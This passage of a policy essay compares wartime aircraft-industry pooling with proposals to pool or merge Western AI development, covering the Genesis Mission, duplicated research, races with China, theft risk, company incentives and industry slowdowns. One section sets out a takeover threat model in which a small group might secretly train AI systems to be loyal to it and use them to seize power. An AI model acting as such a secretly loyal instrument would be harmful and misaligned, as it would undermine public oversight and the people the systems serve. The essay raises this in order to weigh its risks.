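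Rivals Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI have all signed collaboration agreements with the Department of Energy, according to its *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, which doesn't list Meta. In February 2026 the department set up a consortium with working groups led by its members, including one on developing and validating AI models, according to *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026). These groups are the nearest current equivalent of the council's committees, but the department hasn't explained whether rivals compare training methods in them.

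The companies have mostly promised the use of their products. In July the Department of Energy (2026) listed computing credits, access to AI models, scientific expertise and money among the contributions of the consortium's members, which then included 41 companies, non-profits and foundations. In October eleven technology companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*. The chip makers Nvidia and AMD together pledged $1.5 billion of this, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each.

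The companies are therefore doing roughly what Douglas did when it let Consolidated use a press overnight. A physicist who gets free use of an Anthropic model doesn't learn how Anthropic trained it, and neither does OpenAI. The order also requires policies to protect trade secrets, and the Department of Energy's *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612 REV1a* leaves the partners in each project to divide the intellectual property.

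The aircraft makers had far more reason to cooperate than the companies in Genesis do, because the government was buying nearly everything they built. An industry executive told ExecutiveGov that companies contribute to Genesis in the hope of future revenue. The government has promised $5 billion of its own, but LawAI, a legal research institute, pointed out that an executive order can't create new funding or legal authority. The department therefore depends on Congress and on what companies are willing to give.

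Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’* that in November 2026 the administration was also planning to name more than two dozen "national champions", including OpenAI and Anthropic, and help them sell abroad. That would support rivals without giving them a reason to share their methods.

### Would pooling save work?

The simplest argument for pooling is that rival companies are probably running many of the same experiments. Suppose three companies each spend $1 billion a year on experiments, and each spends 40 per cent of that on questions all three are studying. If they did that work once and shared the results, together they would save $800 million of the $3 billion. These figures are invented, and outsiders don't know the real overlap. The aircraft makers' trade association never estimated its members' overlap either.

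The council's record supports the argument in principle. Its engineering committee gave each test of a substitute material to one laboratory instead of eight. AI companies might avoid even more duplicated work, because their products are more alike. A lesson from building a fighter was often of little use on a transport line, but a better way to train one company's language model would probably work on another's.

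On the other hand, the laboratories lost the chance to catch one another's mistakes, and a merged AI project would have the same problem on a much larger scale. Forethought expects a single project to be more bureaucratic and perhaps less innovative. If one team decides a training method won't work, nobody else will be trying it. The aircraft companies kept their own engineers and factories, so a company could still try an idea the others had rejected.

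### Would it give one country a lead?

Supporters also hope that pooling would put the United States further ahead of China. Forethought describes how this might make AI development safer as well as faster. Combining the West's computing power would speed up the work, and a country with a long lead would have time to slow down later, when the systems become dangerous.

Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead of China and merging its AI projects would add six months. It could then pause for up to 18 months without losing first place. But if China merged its own projects in response and also gained six months, the lead would return to 12 months, and both countries would reach the dangerous stage sooner. Forethought thinks China might also try harder to steal the technology, or blockade Taiwan to slow the Americans down. A government that had merged its companies to beat China could also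 find it politically harder to pause.

In March 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and two other industry figures criticised the commission's plan for assuming that rivals would "acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide". They argued that rivals would instead sabotage any country that came close to superintelligence. Experts at RAND, a policy research institute, replied that this was too optimistic about deterrence. Cloud computing spreads AI work over many sites, they wrote, so there might be no single place to knock out, and it would be hard to tell how far a rival had got. Their doubts weaken the claim that sabotage would stop a national project, but not the worry that another country might speed up its own work or attack.

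The aircraft council can't show whether pooling provokes rival countries, because Germany and Japan were already at war with the United States. The B-17 pool suggests that merging takes time. Douglas and Vega had Boeing's drawings and cooperation, and still took about two years to reach 100 bombers a month each. AI companies that stopped to combine their systems and staff could lose part of their lead before they gained anything.

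The worry about speed also applies to the companies themselves. In 1942 hardly anyone on the Allied side thought America might build bombers too fast, so a method that saved time was plainly good. But the heads of several leading AI companies have asked for a slower pace. A shared method that halves the time needed to train the next model also leaves half as much time to prepare for it. A supporter of pooling can answer that the country will use its lead to pause, but this depends on a future government wanting to.

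### Would it end the race?

A single Western AI project would have no Western competitor to beat. Forethought thinks this benefit might be smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project could still race each other, and regulation could reduce racing between separate companies. Competition also has some good effects, since it leads companies to examine their rivals' systems for faults, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers can recognise them.

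The aircraft makers could share know-how because the government had already divided the work among them. Forming a council of AI companies would not by itself recreate the conditions of 1942. A government would also have to buy most of the companies' output or assign them separate markets.

If the companies shared their methods but went on selling to the same customers, the race might well get worse. Forethought argues that a smaller lead gives countries a stronger reason to race, and this seems to apply to companies too. A company that is six months ahead can use some of that time for extra safety tests, but not if its rivals have just received its methods. This is a serious objection to a council of competing AI companies, though not to a full merger.

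### What a thief or a rival could use

Aircraft know-how was of limited use without a factory. A spy with a complete set of B-17 drawings would still have needed presses, jigs, aluminium and thousands of workers to build the plane.

Training methods also need equipment, in the form of large numbers of specialised chips, and engineers who understand the work. But a company that has these can often adopt a new method by changing its software, without building new tooling or retraining a workforce of 100,000. Researchers describe the gain as an increase in effective computing power, which counts better methods as if they were extra chips. If a method halves the computing needed for a given result, a company with 100,000 chips can train as though it had 200,000. A university with 100 chips would get the equivalent of 200, which is still far too few to build a leading model.

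A finished model's weights can be used with much less equipment. Someone who steals them doesn't have to repeat the training or understand how it worked, and needs far fewer chips to run the model than its maker used to train it. It is as if a thief could take one bomber and copy it almost for free. Other know-how is harder to steal or pool, as an aircraft foreman's was. Examples are an engineer's memory of which experiments failed and her sense of when a training run is about to go wrong.

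The form pooling takes determines how much it increases the risk of theft. Suppose five companies each have a 10 per cent chance in a given year of losing their training methods to a thief, independently of one another. The chance that at least one loses its methods is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one theft | What the thief gets |
|---|---|---|
| Five companies keep their own secrets | 41% | Usually one company's methods |
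| Five companies share their methods | 41% | All five companies' methods |
| One merged project, as well protected as one company | 10% | All five companies' methods |

On these figures, sharing among separate companies is the worst arrangement, because a thief can choose the company with the weakest security and get everything. A merged project looks much better, and Forethought expects it to have stronger protection than any single company, probably with government help. But it would also be a more valuable target, so attacks might be more serious and come earlier. Forethought is unsure which effect would be larger. It also thinks the government could secure several projects if it chose to, in which case a merger would improve security less.

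### Who would control a single project

Forethought's best guess was that merging the Western projects would probably be harmful overall, mainly because it would concentrate power. It stressed how unsure it was, but said no one should be very confident that centralising would be good.

If the project had no competitors, fewer outsiders would have both the expertise to notice wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. The project would also have less reason to sell its best systems to others, and could keep them for itself and the government it worked with. Forethought feared that, in the worst case, a small group could use these systems to seize power, perhaps after secretly training them to be loyal to the group. Rules could limit the project, but a monopoly could ignore them once it became powerful enough, whereas a company that must compete to survive has to offer its customers something. *AI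 centralization and the One Ring* makes a deliberately one-sided case about these dangers, but concedes that a single project might still be the best available option, because separate developers may find it harder to maintain high safety standards.

The aircraft council never had this sort of power, since it couldn't order a member to do anything. But the industry's patent pool, a wartime measure of 1917, outlasted both wars. A project started in an emergency may also continue after the emergency ends, especially if the people running it benefit from keeping it.

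### Who would pay for the next method

Companies will invest less in research if they have to give away the results. Suppose a company can spend $500 million to find a better training method. If it alone has the method, it will earn an extra $2 billion before its rivals catch up. If it has to share the method immediately with three rivals, competition will pass most of the benefit on to customers, and each company will earn only $200 million more. The company would lose $300 million, so it wouldn't do the research.

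The aircraft makers mostly avoided this problem because the government repaid their costs and financed many of their factories. AI companies pay for most of their research with sales and money from investors, who expect a return.

A fee could solve the problem in principle. If each of the three rivals paid $100 million for the method, its inventor would just break even and the rivals would still come out ahead. The aircraft patent pool similarly charged set royalties. But anyone could read a patent before using it, whereas the buyer of a secret method can't judge its worth until the seller reveals it, and by then has less reason to pay. Selling older weights avoids this difficulty because a buyer can test the model through its ordinary service before buying.

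### Asking and ordering

So far the government has mostly asked AI companies to contribute, but it has at least considered ordering one of them to cooperate on other matters. According to Cassel's *Sam Altman wonders*, which cites Fortune magazine, officials suggested using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic accept their terms for military contracts. That dispute was about what the military could do with Anthropic's models, not about sharing methods with rivals. Altman said officials had not threatened OpenAI, but he called the government's fight with Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent", according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). He has also said that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he may not think this likely. Anthropic still made its Genesis pledge in October.

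During the war, aircraft companies gave up more at the government's request, as Boeing did with the B-17, than through the voluntary council. Officials could probably compel AI companies to hand over model weights, because it is fairly easy to run a model and check that it performs as well as it should. Compelling a company to teach a rival its methods would be much harder, because an engineer could hand over the code but leave out the failed experiments, and nobody outside her company would know. The council's card index had the same problem, even though its members had chosen to take part.

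Any scheme that compelled AI companies to share know-how would also need a way to compensate them. Boeing kept its own large orders while it taught Douglas and Vega to build its bomber. An AI company that had to teach its competitors would lose customers to them, which would give it a reason to explain its methods badly.

### Sharing in order to slow down

Some AI company leaders now want their companies to cooperate for the opposite purpose, to limit the pace of progress. In September 2026 Amodei and Altman told the UN Security Council that they were willing to slow down, and urged governments to agree on safety rules. A day earlier President Trump had told the General Assembly that he wanted no part of international AI regulation, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

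Companies that agreed to slow down would have to tell one another how much computing power they were using, what their newest models could do and when they planned to train the next ones, but they wouldn't need to exchange training methods. Each would also want proof that the others were keeping to the agreement.

That proof matters far more here than it did to the aircraft makers. If Lockheed had left a report out of the card index, the other members would have lost one report. An AI company that secretly kept training during a pause could take the lead, and the companies that kept their promise would lose the most. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could check some of this if they could see enough of the companies' computing.

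The wartime measure most like a slowdown is the East Coast council's effort to stop its members from hiring away one another's workers. It probably also put part of the burden on people who had no say in it. In an AI slowdown, customers might wait longer for better products or pay more for existing ones.

A law could impose a slowdown without requiring the companies to trust one another. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules. It would also ban what Casar called "AI building AI". Executives who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be forced to surrender their technology for destruction. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it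 was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Democrats will control Congress from 2027, but the president resists anything that might hinder the industry, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

Forethought suggested a less drastic rule, under which separate companies would need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. The body could set a common pace without requiring companies to reveal their methods to rivals. But an American body could bind only companies subject to American law, and they would lose ground to foreign competitors unless other governments adopted similar limits.
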